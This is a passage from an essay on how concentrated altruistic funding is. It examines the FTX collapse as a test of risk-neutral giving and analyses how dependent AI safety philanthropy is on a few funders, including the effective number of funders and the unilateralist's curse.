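Offsetting can therefore go wrong in the same way as gambling. If the founders have only $100 million and every other member moves entirely into bonds, the pool has a third of the exposure it should have. Well-informed people can also disagree about which direction to correct in. Christiano recommended risky assets because he thought other altruists were too timid, while Trammell recommended cautious ones because he thought the community was probably taking too much risk. Members need to know roughly how far the pool is from the right exposure and how many others are already correcting for it.

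That information is hard to get. Private companies have no daily share price, most donors do not publish their investments, and some founders who intend to donate will change their minds. Large funders and their advisers know the most, since they know their own holdings and talk to other major donors. They could publish an estimate of the pool's exposure, and smaller donors could choose their investments accordingly. This would be more useful than general advice to be bold or cautious, because members could see when others had already diversified enough.

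The incentive to hold safe assets is weaker in practice than in theory. A member who cares only about the whole pool, as *Asset allocation and leverage for altruists with constraints* assumes altruists do, should be as willing to hold bonds as to found a company. But a successful founder gains wealth, status and influence over which projects get funded, while a bondholder who protected the pool gets little attention and has less to give away in a boom. Members who disagree about the best way to reduce AI risk may also each prefer a gamble that could put them in charge.

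Bonds also do little about idiosyncratic risk when the pool depends on one or two companies. Trammell suggested that the other members look for firms and industries that tend to do well when those companies do badly. Such investments rarely offset the losses closely, because a company can fail through fraud or bad management while its industry prospers. If one founder holds half of the pool, the other members cannot replace what would be lost if the founder's company failed. Only the founder can reduce the risk much, by selling shares and investing the money elsewhere.

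## What the collapse of FTX tested

In 2021 about a third of the effective altruism movement's money was in one founder's company, and he could not easily sell his shares. Sam Bankman-Fried had started the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019, and he said he wanted the profits so he could give them away. Both companies failed in November 2022. Their failure is the largest test so far of the portfolio argument.

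### FTX's share of the pool

In July 2021 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that donors had committed $46.1 billion to effective altruist causes, though he warned that the total could easily be off by $10 billion (80,000 Hours, *Is effective altruism growing?*, 2021).

| Donors | Committed money | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | $22.5 billion | 49% |
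| FTX's founders | $16.5 billion | 36% |
| GiveWell's other donors | $3.3 billion | 7% |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | $2.0 billion | 4% |
| Everyone else | $1.8 billion | 4% |

Sixteen months before FTX collapsed, Todd had publicly estimated that its shares were about five times as volatile as Facebook's, which made up much of Good Ventures' wealth. If he was right, FTX's founders carried nearly four times as much risk as Good Ventures with three quarters as much money. He had also written that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value in a market crash, and that its founders could not sell a large part of their stake without crashing the price. He had advised other effective altruists to prefer investments that did not move with FTX or Facebook.

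By mid-2022 Forbes put Bankman-Fried's wealth at $24 billion. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* estimates that the whole pool peaked near $50 billion, so he may have held almost half of it.

FTX's share of actual spending was much smaller. In 2021 the movement was spending about $420 million a year, of which FTX's founders gave only a few million. That changed in February 2022, when the FTX Future Fund launched to make grants to improve humanity's long-term prospects. According to Fortune (2022), the fund planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, and had awarded $160 million by September.

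The FTX Future Fund (2022) published a breakdown in June, when it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of them, worth $20 million. Outsiders with budgets from the fund made most of the AI awards, and many of the fund's smaller grants paid students or people changing careers. FTX's much larger purchase of shares in the AI company Anthropic was an investment, not a grant. Nobody has published an estimate of FTX's share of the money committed to AI safety alone. That share was probably above 36%, because Bankman-Fried meant to focus on safeguarding the future, while Good Ventures also gave heavily to global health.

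### What Bankman-Fried said about risk

Bankman-Fried explained his approach in an 80,000 Hours (2022) interview recorded in February 2022 and released in April. Alameda was already making money when he was deciding whether to start FTX. He was the most optimistic person at the company, yet he gave the exchange only a 20% chance of any success. But the leading exchanges earned a few billion dollars a year, so even after heavy discounts he valued the attempt at roughly $1 billion. This was an ordinary use of the portfolio argument. In 2019 his fortune was small next to the pool, and if the exchange had never attracted customers, it would have had no customer money to lose.

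By 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried was applying the same reasoning to a fortune of tens of billions of dollars. He told 80,000 Hours that donors could probably spend at least $100 billion before they risked running out of good uses for it, so an altruist should be "pretty aggressive". He estimated that he had a less than 10% chance of giving away under $1 billion and about a 50% chance of giving away more than $50 billion.

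The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, broadly agreed. His written introduction to the episode compared a certain $1 billion for charity with a 10% chance of $15 billion, and called it "totally rational" to take the gamble because its expected value is higher. Whether he was right depends on how much money other donors have. Suppose value is logarithmic in total funding. If other donors hold $30 billion for the same causes, roughly what Todd's table leaves without FTX, the gamble does about 24% more good than the certain billion. If they hold $5 billion, it does about 24% less. The two options are equal at about $11.5 billion. A donor to effective altruism as a whole could therefore defend the gamble, but a donor who cared only about AI safety, a much smaller field, could not.

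The Future Fund's experience gave little support to the idea that returns would stay flat up to $100 billion. It received over 1,700 applications in an open call and funded 4% of them, and it attracted fewer founders and fewer very large projects than it had hoped. However, its outside grantmakers found projects that the staff would have missed, and the staff thought these were about as good as the rest. The fund could clearly use more money than it had spent by June, but this is little evidence of how well it could use hundreds of times as much.

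Bankman-Fried told Stanford's effective altruists that a plan with more than a 30% chance of success was not ambitious enough. He added that there was "no special virtue" in having at least some impact, and that someone whose venture failed should try another. A student who fails can usually do that, but the advice works less well for a company that holds other people's savings. When the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of destroying it, Bankman-Fried said that, with some caveats, he would play.

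### How FTX failed

Cryptocurrency prices fell from late 2021. In May 2022 Luna, a large cryptocurrency, collapsed along with its sister coin, and Alameda's lenders began demanding their money back. Ellison later testified that Alameda repaid them with FTX customers' money.

On 2 November a news site published details of Alameda's balance sheet. Much of its wealth was in FTT, a token FTX had created. FTT's value depended on FTX's success, so Alameda's reserves would lose their value just when FTX needed help. Four days later Changpeng Zhao, who ran the rival exchange Binance and held more than $500 million of FTT, announced that he would sell it. Alameda spent heavily but failed to hold the price at $22. Customers withdrew about $5 billion, and on 8 November FTX stopped paying them. Binance agreed to buy the company but backed out the next day after looking at its accounts. FTX filed for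 bankruptcy on 11 November with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing.

The Future Fund's staff resigned that week and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Bankman-Fried's other giving stopped too. Fortune reported that his family's foundation had put on hold further payments that ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, had expected in April 2023 and April 2024. ProPublica said it would continue the work with other money.

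In November 2023 a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. Ellison and two other senior colleagues had pleaded guilty and testified against him. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison, finding that customers had lost $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and Alameda's lenders $1.3 billion. The bankrupt estate later recovered enough to repay most customers what their accounts had been worth in November 2022. Kaplan did not accept that repayment undid the crime. He said Bankman-Fried had known his conduct was criminal and that he regretted making a very bad bet on the likelihood of getting caught.

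### The movement's two largest fortunes shrank together

The movement could have absorbed much of the loss if another major donor's wealth had held up. But in 2022 the American stock market fell by about 19%, Facebook's parent company Meta and Bitcoin each fell by 64%, and Asana, the software company that Moskovitz co-founded, fell by about 80%. Todd had traced most of the movement's recent growth in wealth to the boom in technology shares and cryptocurrencies.

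*Overall Open Philanthropy funding* records that in November 2022 Moskovitz said Bloomberg's estimate of his wealth, $11.3 billion, was about right, apart from some $3 billion already in his foundation. The table uses Todd's assumption that Moskovitz would give away 90% of the total, and leaves the figures for the other donors unchanged.

| Donors | July 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | $22.5 billion | $12.9 billion |
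| FTX's founders | $16.5 billion | About zero |
| Everyone else | $7.1 billion | $7.1 billion |
| Total | $46.1 billion | $20.0 billion |

The pool lost 57% of its value. It would have lost 36% if only FTX had failed and 21% if only Good Ventures had shrunk. Together, the two losses did more harm than the sum of what each would have done alone. The harm was nearly a quarter greater than that sum if value is logarithmic in the pool's size, and about 60% greater at a relative risk aversion of 2.

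Even without the fraud, the market-wide fall in cryptocurrencies was enough to destroy most of FTX's contribution to the pool. Coinbase, a listed exchange that kept its customers' money safe, lost 86% of its market value in the same year. An honestly run FTX might have lost about as much, which would have removed some $14 billion of the $16.5 billion in Todd's table. The fraud, an idiosyncratic risk, removed the rest, along with billions of dollars that belonged to other people. The two risks were connected, since the market's fall left Alameda short of money.

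Forecasters had seen the risk of a fall in FTX's value much more clearly than the risk of fraud and total collapse. In early 2022, about 40 people on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that FTX would default on any customer deposits that year at 1%. Todd wrote afterwards that a 90% fall in FTX's value would probably have been manageable by itself. People were surprised by the alleged fraud, and that everything connected to FTX could lose all its value at once.

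Open Philanthropy's total grants rose from about $400 million in 2021 to over $650 million in 2022, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (2023). But it gave GiveWell's recommended charities $350 million that year instead of the $500 million it had planned. Open Philanthropy (2022) said that its available assets had fallen by about 40% since the end of 2021. It thought its giving to GiveWell should fall by a larger percentage than its assets, and its giving to less flexible programmes by a smaller one.

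Open Philanthropy said in November 2022 that it would have to raise its bar for grants meant to protect humanity's long-term future, including AI safety grants, because FTX's former grantees would need money and because its own capital had fallen. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, it estimated that only about 55% of its own grantmaking in this area over the previous 18 months would have passed the new bar. It thought the other 45% had been worth funding when money was plentiful.

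Todd guessed that the movement's capital had fallen to about a third, and that an extra dollar was doing about twice as much good as before. Taken at face value, these numbers imply a relative risk aversion of about 0.6. But he chose a factor of two rather than three because future donations would soften the loss. If the pool including those donations had halved, the implied relative risk aversion would be 1, the value for logarithmic utility, so his guess may just restate the logarithmic assumption.

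Open Philanthropy later said that its assets "fell by half and then recovered half their losses", which left them about a quarter below where they had started. Moskovitz could wait for share prices to recover, unlike FTX's founders.

### How much effective altruist ideas contributed

In *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism*, written within days of the bankruptcy, Vipul Naik claimed that Bankman-Fried took extreme risks as a crude way of maximising expected value as he saw it. He also claimed that at least part of Bankman-Fried's motivation came from effective altruism, particularly from arguments by its leaders, including people at 80,000 Hours. Naik did not claim that the movement encouraged dishonesty, and he thought personality probably explained a lot.

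Naik's evidence for the second claim was partly biographical. The philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, had persuaded Bankman-Fried, then a student, to earn money to give away. Naik guessed that without this push, Bankman-Fried would probably have worked for a charity. Without the encouragement to be more ambitious, he might have stayed at Jane Street, the trading firm where he first worked. And if he had not believed that an altruist's money has no diminishing returns, he would probably have cashed out after Alameda's early success.

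The last guess rests on an explanation of why startups usually become more careful as they grow. Founders have more to lose and are attached to what they have built, while investors, employees and regulators press for caution. Naik argued that the founder's own reasons for caution barely applied to Bankman-Fried. If each extra dollar is worth as much as the last, a favourable bet looks as attractive when a company is worth $5 billion as when it is worth $5 million. Bankman-Fried also seems to have treated zero as the worst outcome, although a company that holds deposits can end up owing far more than it has.

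Someone who had worked with Bankman-Fried replied that he had seemed extremely ambitious and hard to influence, and doubted that the movement's culture had much effect on him. Another reader thought the advice was sound for most careers but wrong for finance. In research or startups, most attempts achieve little and a few achieve a great deal, so people who learn from typical results take too little risk. An exchange makes steady profits in most years and occasionally collapses, so its managers learn to take too much risk.

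Bankman-Fried's error about diminishing returns explains less than it first seems to. In *Sam Bankman-Fried and the geometry of conscience*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he would have urged Bankman-Fried to value money logarithmically, or at least to prefer $1 billion in hand to $15 billion with a 50% chance of vanishing. But for a donor to a shared cause, logarithmic value does not support that preference if other donors have more than about $77 million, because the gamble then does more good on average. Aaronson gave a stronger reason in the same sentence, describing a loss that leaves customers, employees and the whole movement "with less than nothing". If the gamble risks a loss like that, it can be bad even for somebody who values every dollar equally.

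Poor controls made such a loss more likely. John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy and had earlier managed what was left of Enron, told the court that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". A few people controlled the whole group, and FTX's software let them move customers' money to Alameda without setting off an alarm. A functioning board and honest accounts might have stopped the transfers, whatever Bankman-Fried believed about expected value.

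Commentators disagree about whether the fraud was a gamble of the kind he recommended. In *The Strange Case of Samuel Bankman-Fried*, published in Project Syndicate during the trial, the law professor Eric Posner concluded that the alleged fraud was a bet that had gone wrong. He drew on a biography in which Bankman-Fried calculates an expected value for everything he does. Todd thought the fraud was probably a bad bet even by Bankman-Fried's own standards, since he was likely to be caught and the damage would be enormous. To explain why Bankman-Fried misjudged it so badly, Todd put more weight on personality and weak oversight than on common views about risk, though he allowed that extreme views on risk may have helped the founders rationalise what they did.

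Self-interest could also explain the fraud. When a firm is close to bankruptcy, its owner has almost nothing left to lose and further losses fall on creditors, so a selfish owner has good reason to gamble with whatever money he can reach. Alameda may have been in that position by mid-2022. If so, a fraud by a risk-neutral altruist would have looked much the same from outside as one by a desperate businessman.

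80,000 Hours quickly withdrew its support, saying in *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022) that it would stop presenting Bankman-Fried as a positive example of a high-impact career. Six months later, 80,000 Hours (2023) said it now used him as a negative example and was more sceptical of highly ambitious plans to earn money for charity. It also told readers to seek upsides only after limiting downsides, for themselves and for the world. It thought it plausible that his "unusual willingness to fully embrace naive maximising" had contributed to the decisions behind the collapse.

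Wiblin wrote that his introduction to the interview with Bankman-Fried had been "somewhere between an oversimplification and an error". In the small fields that Bankman-Fried cared about most, $15 billion would have multiplied the available money two to five times, so Wiblin would lean towards a certain $1 billion over a chance of $15 billion. One reader doubted that the value of an extra grant would fall by the factor of roughly three needed to justify this preference. Wiblin added that organisations build plans around a foundation's existing money, and that businesses, and so donors, tend to do badly at the same time. He said he had held these views all along. Although he was interviewing someone with a billion dollars to risk, he said his remarks had been meant for listeners, who would almost never have that much.

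### Which premises failed

Three premises of the portfolio argument were false for FTX in 2022. Bankman-Fried's stake was too large a part of the pool for its value to be close to linear. His results were not independent of other members', because a fall in technology shares and cryptocurrencies hit both him and Good Ventures. The losses also extended beyond his own stake, since customers and lenders lost billions and some grantees later faced legal claims for money they had already received.

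The remaining premise, that the total pool of money matters and not whose money does the good, survived the collapse. As the argument predicts, other donors made up some of the loss. Open Philanthropy considered funding FTX's former grantees, and ProPublica found other money. The help was limited because the largest remaining donor had also just lost a large part of his fortune.

After the collapse of FTX, the argument still holds for an engineer with $1 million and an honest startup whose success has little to do with the rest of the pool. But its premises also described Bankman-Fried fairly well when he founded FTX, so someone who relies on them needs to recheck them as her wealth grows, especially once she holds other people's money.

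One fraud is weak evidence about whether the doctrine makes fraud more likely. Suppose that a tenth of the founders of large cryptocurrency firms commit a major fraud, and that a belief in risk-neutral altruism either makes no difference or doubles the rate. Someone who thinks these two possibilities equally likely, and then learns that one believer committed fraud, should raise the probability that the belief doubles the rate from 50% to only 67%. Even that increase is probably too large, since commentators picked out Bankman-Fried's beliefs after his company had failed. A fair comparison would also count founders who held the same beliefs and ran honest companies, and those who committed fraud without any interest in altruism. Too few people have both held these beliefs and controlled a fortune of this size to make that comparison yet.

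## How concentrated AI safety funding is

After FTX failed, the AI safety movement depended mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. They supply most of Coefficient Giving's budget, and Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of the AI safety grants that Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) counted for 2025. Its share will probably fall to between half and two thirds in 2026, because other funders are growing too.

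Manifund, an online platform where people fund projects in public, includes itself in its list of funders. Many of its figures are best guesses from public information. The shares in the table are calculated from its estimates of what each funder gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Share | Expected 2026 ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 54.0% |
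| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 200 | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 100 | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | – | 100 | 5.4% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6.2% | 64 | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2.4% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 2.6% | 40 | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 20 | 1.1% |
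| Four smaller funders | 7 | 1.3% | 33 | 1.8% |
| Total | 566 | 100% | 1,852 | 100% |

Longview advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit, and Astralis pools donations for work mostly in Europe and Asia. The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes fast grants with several donors' money. Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, is a platform where donors share evaluators and split the cost of grants.

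### The effective number of funders

Thirteen funders of equal size would spread risk well, but these thirteen are very unequal. The effective number of funders corrects for this. It is one divided by the sum of the funders' squared shares, so ten equal funders count as ten, while a funder with 1% of the money hardly counts. For 2025, the squared shares of Coefficient Giving, Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Macroscopic and everyone else add up to

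0.522 + 0.011 + 0.004 + 0.003 + 0.001 = 0.541,

and 1 / 0.541 is about 1.85. For 2026, Coefficient Giving's squared share drops to 0.292, the OpenAI Foundation adds 0.018, Longview 0.012, Macroscopic and Astralis 0.003 each, and the rest 0.002. The sum is 0.330, which gives an effective number of about 3.0.

If each funder's giving had a volatility of 40% and varied independently of the others, the total would have a volatility of 29% with the 2025 shares and 23% with the 2026 shares. With thirteen equal funders, it would be 11%. Dividing the rest of the money among more funders would barely reduce the total's volatility, because the effective number of funders cannot exceed 3.4 as long as Coefficient Giving provides 54%.

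Some of the money appears twice in the table. Coefficient Giving made a $25.6 million grant in 2025 to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now also makes grants. The Tactical Opportunities Fund gives some of its money through Manifund. Manifund thinks such overlaps make little difference. Leaving BlueDot and Manifund out of the 2026 total would raise Coefficient Giving's share by about half a percentage point.

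Coefficient Giving's own figures are a larger source of doubt. Manifund reached $409 million for 2025 by adding up two public grant lists, one for AI and one for catastrophic risks in general. Using the $351 million that Coefficient Giving reported for technical safety, security and building the field would lower its share to 69%. For 2026, the table probably understates its AI giving. Manifund describes the $1 billion as money for all catastrophic risks, including pandemics, but Coefficient Giving forecast over $1 billion for AI safety alone and counted biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million by September.

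The other large figures for 2026 are plans. In June, the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", but it had not published a list by November. Longview's $200 million comes from a recruitment page it has since taken down, and Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that also covers animal welfare. If the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62% and the effective number 2.4. If Coefficient Giving also gave $1.2 billion, its share would be 67%.

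The 2025 column also has gaps. Astralis has no entry, although it raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months, so the table makes Coefficient Giving's share fall somewhat faster than it did. On the other hand, only about $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34 million went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Funding has almost certainly become less concentrated since 2025, but possibly by much less than a fall from 72% to 54%.

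### Separate funds with the same donor

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was the only funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). Moskovitz joined him in 2026, when the main round recommended $63.1 million in grants to 114 organisations, with $34.1 million from Tallinn and $29.0 million from Moskovitz. Both also fund Lightcone Commons. At its launch, Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) listed about $5 million from Moskovitz for the first round and $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that other donors gave another $10 million.

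Moskovitz and Tuna account for about $1,034 million, or 56%, of the 2026 money if it is grouped by donor instead of by fund and all of Coefficient Giving's money is treated as theirs. The effective number falls only from 3.0 to 2.9 because Coefficient Giving already dominates the table.

Because funding is concentrated, a grantee with two funders can be much less diversified than it looks. Suppose a research group gets 60% of its budget from Coefficient Giving and 40% from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Moskovitz also supplied 46% of the fund's 2026 round, so if the group's grant was typical, about 78% of its budget comes from his fortune.

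Coefficient Giving says it directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. If the proportion was the same for AI, Good Ventures supplied about 58% of the 2025 total instead of 72%. This adjustment may not apply to 2026, since *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* expected about $1 billion of AI grants from Good Ventures alone, plus money from other donors.

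Funds with a common donor can still make different decisions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's part-time evaluators may support a project that Coefficient Giving turned down. Moskovitz's $29 million therefore lets grantees get a second opinion, although evaluators who think alike will repeat some of the same mistakes. It does not protect grantees if his fortune shrinks or he loses interest in AI safety. For that protection, they need a donor whose money comes from somewhere else, and even separate fortunes can fall at the same time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes are both heavily exposed to AI.

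### How concentration harms grantees

A small organisation's funding can depend on one or two people at Coefficient Giving. To speed up its grants, Coefficient Giving now requires active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated the proposal. Faster decisions help most applicants, but if the investigator misjudges an organisation that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, few other funders are large enough to take over.

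Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, thinks the real test of whether funding is too concentrated is whether a grantee that lost its main funder could find another to provide most of its funding. He thinks it often couldn't. He has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. A grantee that depends on one funder may drop a good project without proposing it, and the loss wouldn't show up in any record of rejected applications.

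Many of the best grantees want to keep Coefficient Giving's money below half of their budgets, but not every grantee could have done so in 2025. The other funders in the table gave $157 million, so if every grantee had followed this rule, the field could have accepted less than $157 million of the $409 million. On the 2026 figures, the same rule would allow up to about $852 million.

A grantee's independence is hard to judge from a list of its funders. For example, FAR.AI, a technical research organisation, raised over $30 million in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) credits its varied funders with helping it stay independent and survive changes in the funding environment. The same source names five principal supporters but not how much each gave, so one of them may have supplied most of the money. One of the five, the Center for Security and Emerging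 Technology at Georgetown University, has itself received funding from Coefficient Giving. Another, a fund run by an association of AI companies, appears to be winding down.

Grantees also suffer when their main funder overlooks their field. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it was slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety work more valuable, and had to catch up. It was glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund had meanwhile been funding such work independently. But Manifund estimates that the fund gave only about $15 million in 2025, so it could fill only a small part of the gap. When a funder with 72% of the money overlooks a field, most researchers in that field have no other source of funding, which wouldn't be true if the funder had only 5%.

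A dominant donor can also choose to withdraw. In early 2025, Todd wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that Good Ventures provided more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding and had recently stopped supporting several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave over $19 million in the grant round he had just helped judge, above its target of $5 million to $15 million, and still could not fill all the gaps. Funders sometimes stop supporting a single grantee too, for instance over its public statements.

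If Coefficient Giving stopped funding AI safety entirely, the $852 million expected from other funders in 2026 would still exceed the whole field's funding of $566 million in 2025. The movement as a whole could survive on that, but many organisations could not, because they have hired staff and bought computing power relying on Coefficient Giving's larger grants. For example, it has promised Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years. Replacing that one grant would take most of a year's budget at Macroscopic or Astralis.

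### Two large funders or one twice the size

Lewars has argued that people who get rich from AI companies should use part of their giving to build up other funders, until some of them can rival Coefficient Giving. He would rather have two organisations the size of Coefficient Giving than one twice as big. On the 2026 figures, an extra $1 billion a year would reduce the effective number of funders from 3.0 to 2.0 if it went through Coefficient Giving, but would raise the number to 3.8 if a new organisation distributed it.

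Suppose a large funder has a 10% chance of a scandal or crash that removes 90% of its giving. If it is a field's only funder, the field has a 10% chance of losing 90% of its money. If the field has two equal funders who face that risk independently, there is an 18% chance that exactly one fails and the field loses 45%, and a 1% chance that both fail and it loses 90%. The average loss is 9% in either case. But at a relative risk aversion of 1, having two funders reduces the expected harm by about 43%, because losing 90% of the money is more than twice as harmful as losing 45%. A second funder provides no protection against an event that would ruin both.

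Lewars also thinks that separate organisations correct each other's errors better than colleagues in the same office. A dominant funder may try to hire staff with varied views, but one set of priorities still determines which causes and charities they examine. Two organisations can take opposite sides of a close decision, and they can also specialise. Coefficient Giving's grants have ranged from about $12,000 to $160 million, and a student's project and a new research institute need very different levels of scrutiny. A field might do better with some funders who specialise in small, quick grants and others who can finance a successful organisation's growth.

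Lewars uses Warren Buffett as a historical example. In 2006, Buffett pledged most of his fortune to the Gates Foundation instead of starting his own. Observers praised him for putting results before ego and avoiding extra overheads. Lewars sees the decision as a cautionary tale and argues that a second foundation of similar size would have made global health less dependent on one institution's judgement and reputation. Buffett has since decided to leave the foundation nothing when he dies, and in 2026 he left it out of his mid-year gifts for the first time. The example shows that even a very large pledge can end early, but it is weaker evidence that a separate Buffett foundation would have spent the money equally well.

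Lewars doubts that any large organisation can more than double its giving in a year, so he expects new donors' money to build up unspent if it all goes to the same few places. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient Giving was on track to give $2 billion in 2026, about twice as much as the year before, which is consistent with Lewars's limit. But its AI safety commitments nearly tripled, so a lack of capacity there is a weaker argument for new funders than it was a year ago.

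Lewars discloses a financial interest and tells readers to discount his argument accordingly. He runs an advisory firm for major donors and manages a global health fund, and both would gain if donors spread their money more widely. He does not want Coefficient Giving to shrink, and he suggests that most donors should enlarge existing mid-sized funds instead of founding new ones.

### The costs of having more funders

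New funders need experienced staff, who are already scarce. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of 75 full-time people working on AI safety, or about one for every $13 million it expects to give in 2026. A second organisation of the same size and efficiency would need another 75. Coefficient Giving often hires fewer grantmakers in a recruitment round than it planned to. If the new organisation hired 20 of Coefficient Giving's people and nobody replaced them, Coefficient Giving would distribute about $270 million less a year, and the field's total grantmaking would not increase much.

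Lewars replies that funders could recruit outside effective altruism, and points out that about 260,000 aid workers have recently lost their jobs. Many of them know how to run a grant programme, but fewer can judge a proposal in AI interpretability, so his answer is more convincing for global health than for AI safety.

Smaller funders can manage with few full-time staff by paying part-time evaluators, but this limits how carefully they can examine each application. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times, described its 2026 round in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026). Evaluators were supposed to spend about 30 hours on the round, but over 200 applications remained after a first filter, which left about nine minutes for each. Mowshowitz spent far longer than 30 hours and still felt short of time.

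Separate funders may also investigate the same applicant, or each write a large cheque for the same project without knowing about the other's. Lightcone Commons tries to prevent this by having donors rank projects on a shared platform and split the costs. For example, if a donor with a budget of $10 million would give a project up to $100,000, and one with $5 million would give up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets. The larger donor pays about $67,000 and the smaller one $33,000. The smaller donor then pays the last $50,000 alone. The project gets $150,000 instead of $250,000, and the donors can spend the difference elsewhere.

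### The unilateralist's curse

More funders also make it more likely that somebody pays for a harmful project. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each act alone, whoever is most optimistic about the result decides whether it goes ahead.

Suppose applicants propose to publish methods by which AI systems could evade monitoring. They think this will help defenders, but it would help attackers more. Each funder judges the proposal independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it. If one approval is enough for the project to go ahead, the chance that it does is 10% with one funder, 19% (1 − 0.9²) with two, and 79% with fifteen.

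By the same arithmetic, a second funder makes good projects more likely to be funded. If each funder has a 70% chance of approving a good proposal, a single funder rejects 30% of good proposals, while two funders deciding independently both reject only 9%.

| Who decides | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 10% | 70% |
| Any one of 2 funders | 19% | 91% |
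| Any one of 5 funders | 41% | 99.8% |
| Any one of 15 funders | 79% | Nearly 100% |
| At least 3 of 5 funders | 0.9% | 84% |

The best number of funders for a field depends on how bad the harmful projects are. Suppose nine proposals in ten are good and one is harmful. Then adding a second funder is worthwhile unless a harmful project does more than 21 times as much damage as a good project does good. Going from two funders to five is worthwhile only if that ratio is below 3.6. Going from five to fifteen is almost never worthwhile, because five funders already fund nearly every good project, and ten more would mostly add chances for a harmful one to be approved.

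Real funders are not fully independent. They read the same reports, talk to the same experts and sometimes share evaluators, which weakens both the unilateralist's curse and the benefit of a second opinion. The curse also applies only to projects that can do harm. If a weak research project achieves nothing, an over-optimistic funder wastes only its own money.

Lewars accepts that the curse is a serious problem in AI safety, where a well-meaning funder could easily support something dangerous. But he expects the new money to create fewer than fifteen large funders, and he argues that a few who discuss their decisions are safer than one with no equal to challenge it. The last row of the table supports his argument, since five funders who go ahead only when at least three agree approve fewer harmful projects and more good ones than a single funder does. This works only if they form their opinions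 separately before comparing them and accept being outvoted, which a donor with strong convictions may refuse to do.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives about 40 people budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each for approving urgent grants quickly. In 2026 it also set up a panel of nine outside organisations to comment on 30 to 35 grants whose benefits and harms people were debating. The panel cannot veto a grant, but it can warn an optimistic grantmaker that others disagree. Lightcone Commons lets donors read and criticise one another's evaluations, but Habryka deliberately gave them no way to block one another's grants. This protects unusual projects from a cautious majority, but donors who ignore the criticism are still subject to the unilateralist's curse.

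A single large funder can suffer from the unilateralist's curse too. If each grantmaker can approve a project with one colleague's agreement, an applicant may need to persuade only the two most sympathetic grantmakers.

### Which efforts bring in independent money

Astralis has gone furthest in limiting its dependence on any one donor. It pools money from well over a dozen donors in several countries, none dominant. It accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. By August 2026 it had raised more than $60 million for the year and hoped to reach about $100 million. These rules make it more independent than the other pooled funds, but they exclude the AI company employees who are likely to supply much of the new money. Astralis also shares some decisions with Macroscopic, its partner in the *Middle Powers* call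 for proposals, worth about $10 million, according to Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026).

Longview brings in more money. It has its own donors and staff, and Coefficient Giving describes Longview's advice as independent. Some of those donors might have given to AI safety anyway, but Longview offers them an alternative to Coefficient Giving's judgement. The Tactical Opportunities Fund does the same on a smaller scale and has proved useful, but it has only about one full-time employee, so its donors rely less on Coefficient Giving but become dependent on a single fund manager.

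A few new funders are clearly separate from Moskovitz and Tallinn. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million in September 2026, to be spent over three to seven years. Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund Schmidt Sciences, which has not published a total for its 2026 AI safety grants. Manifund estimates the total at about $20 million, twice the 2025 figure.

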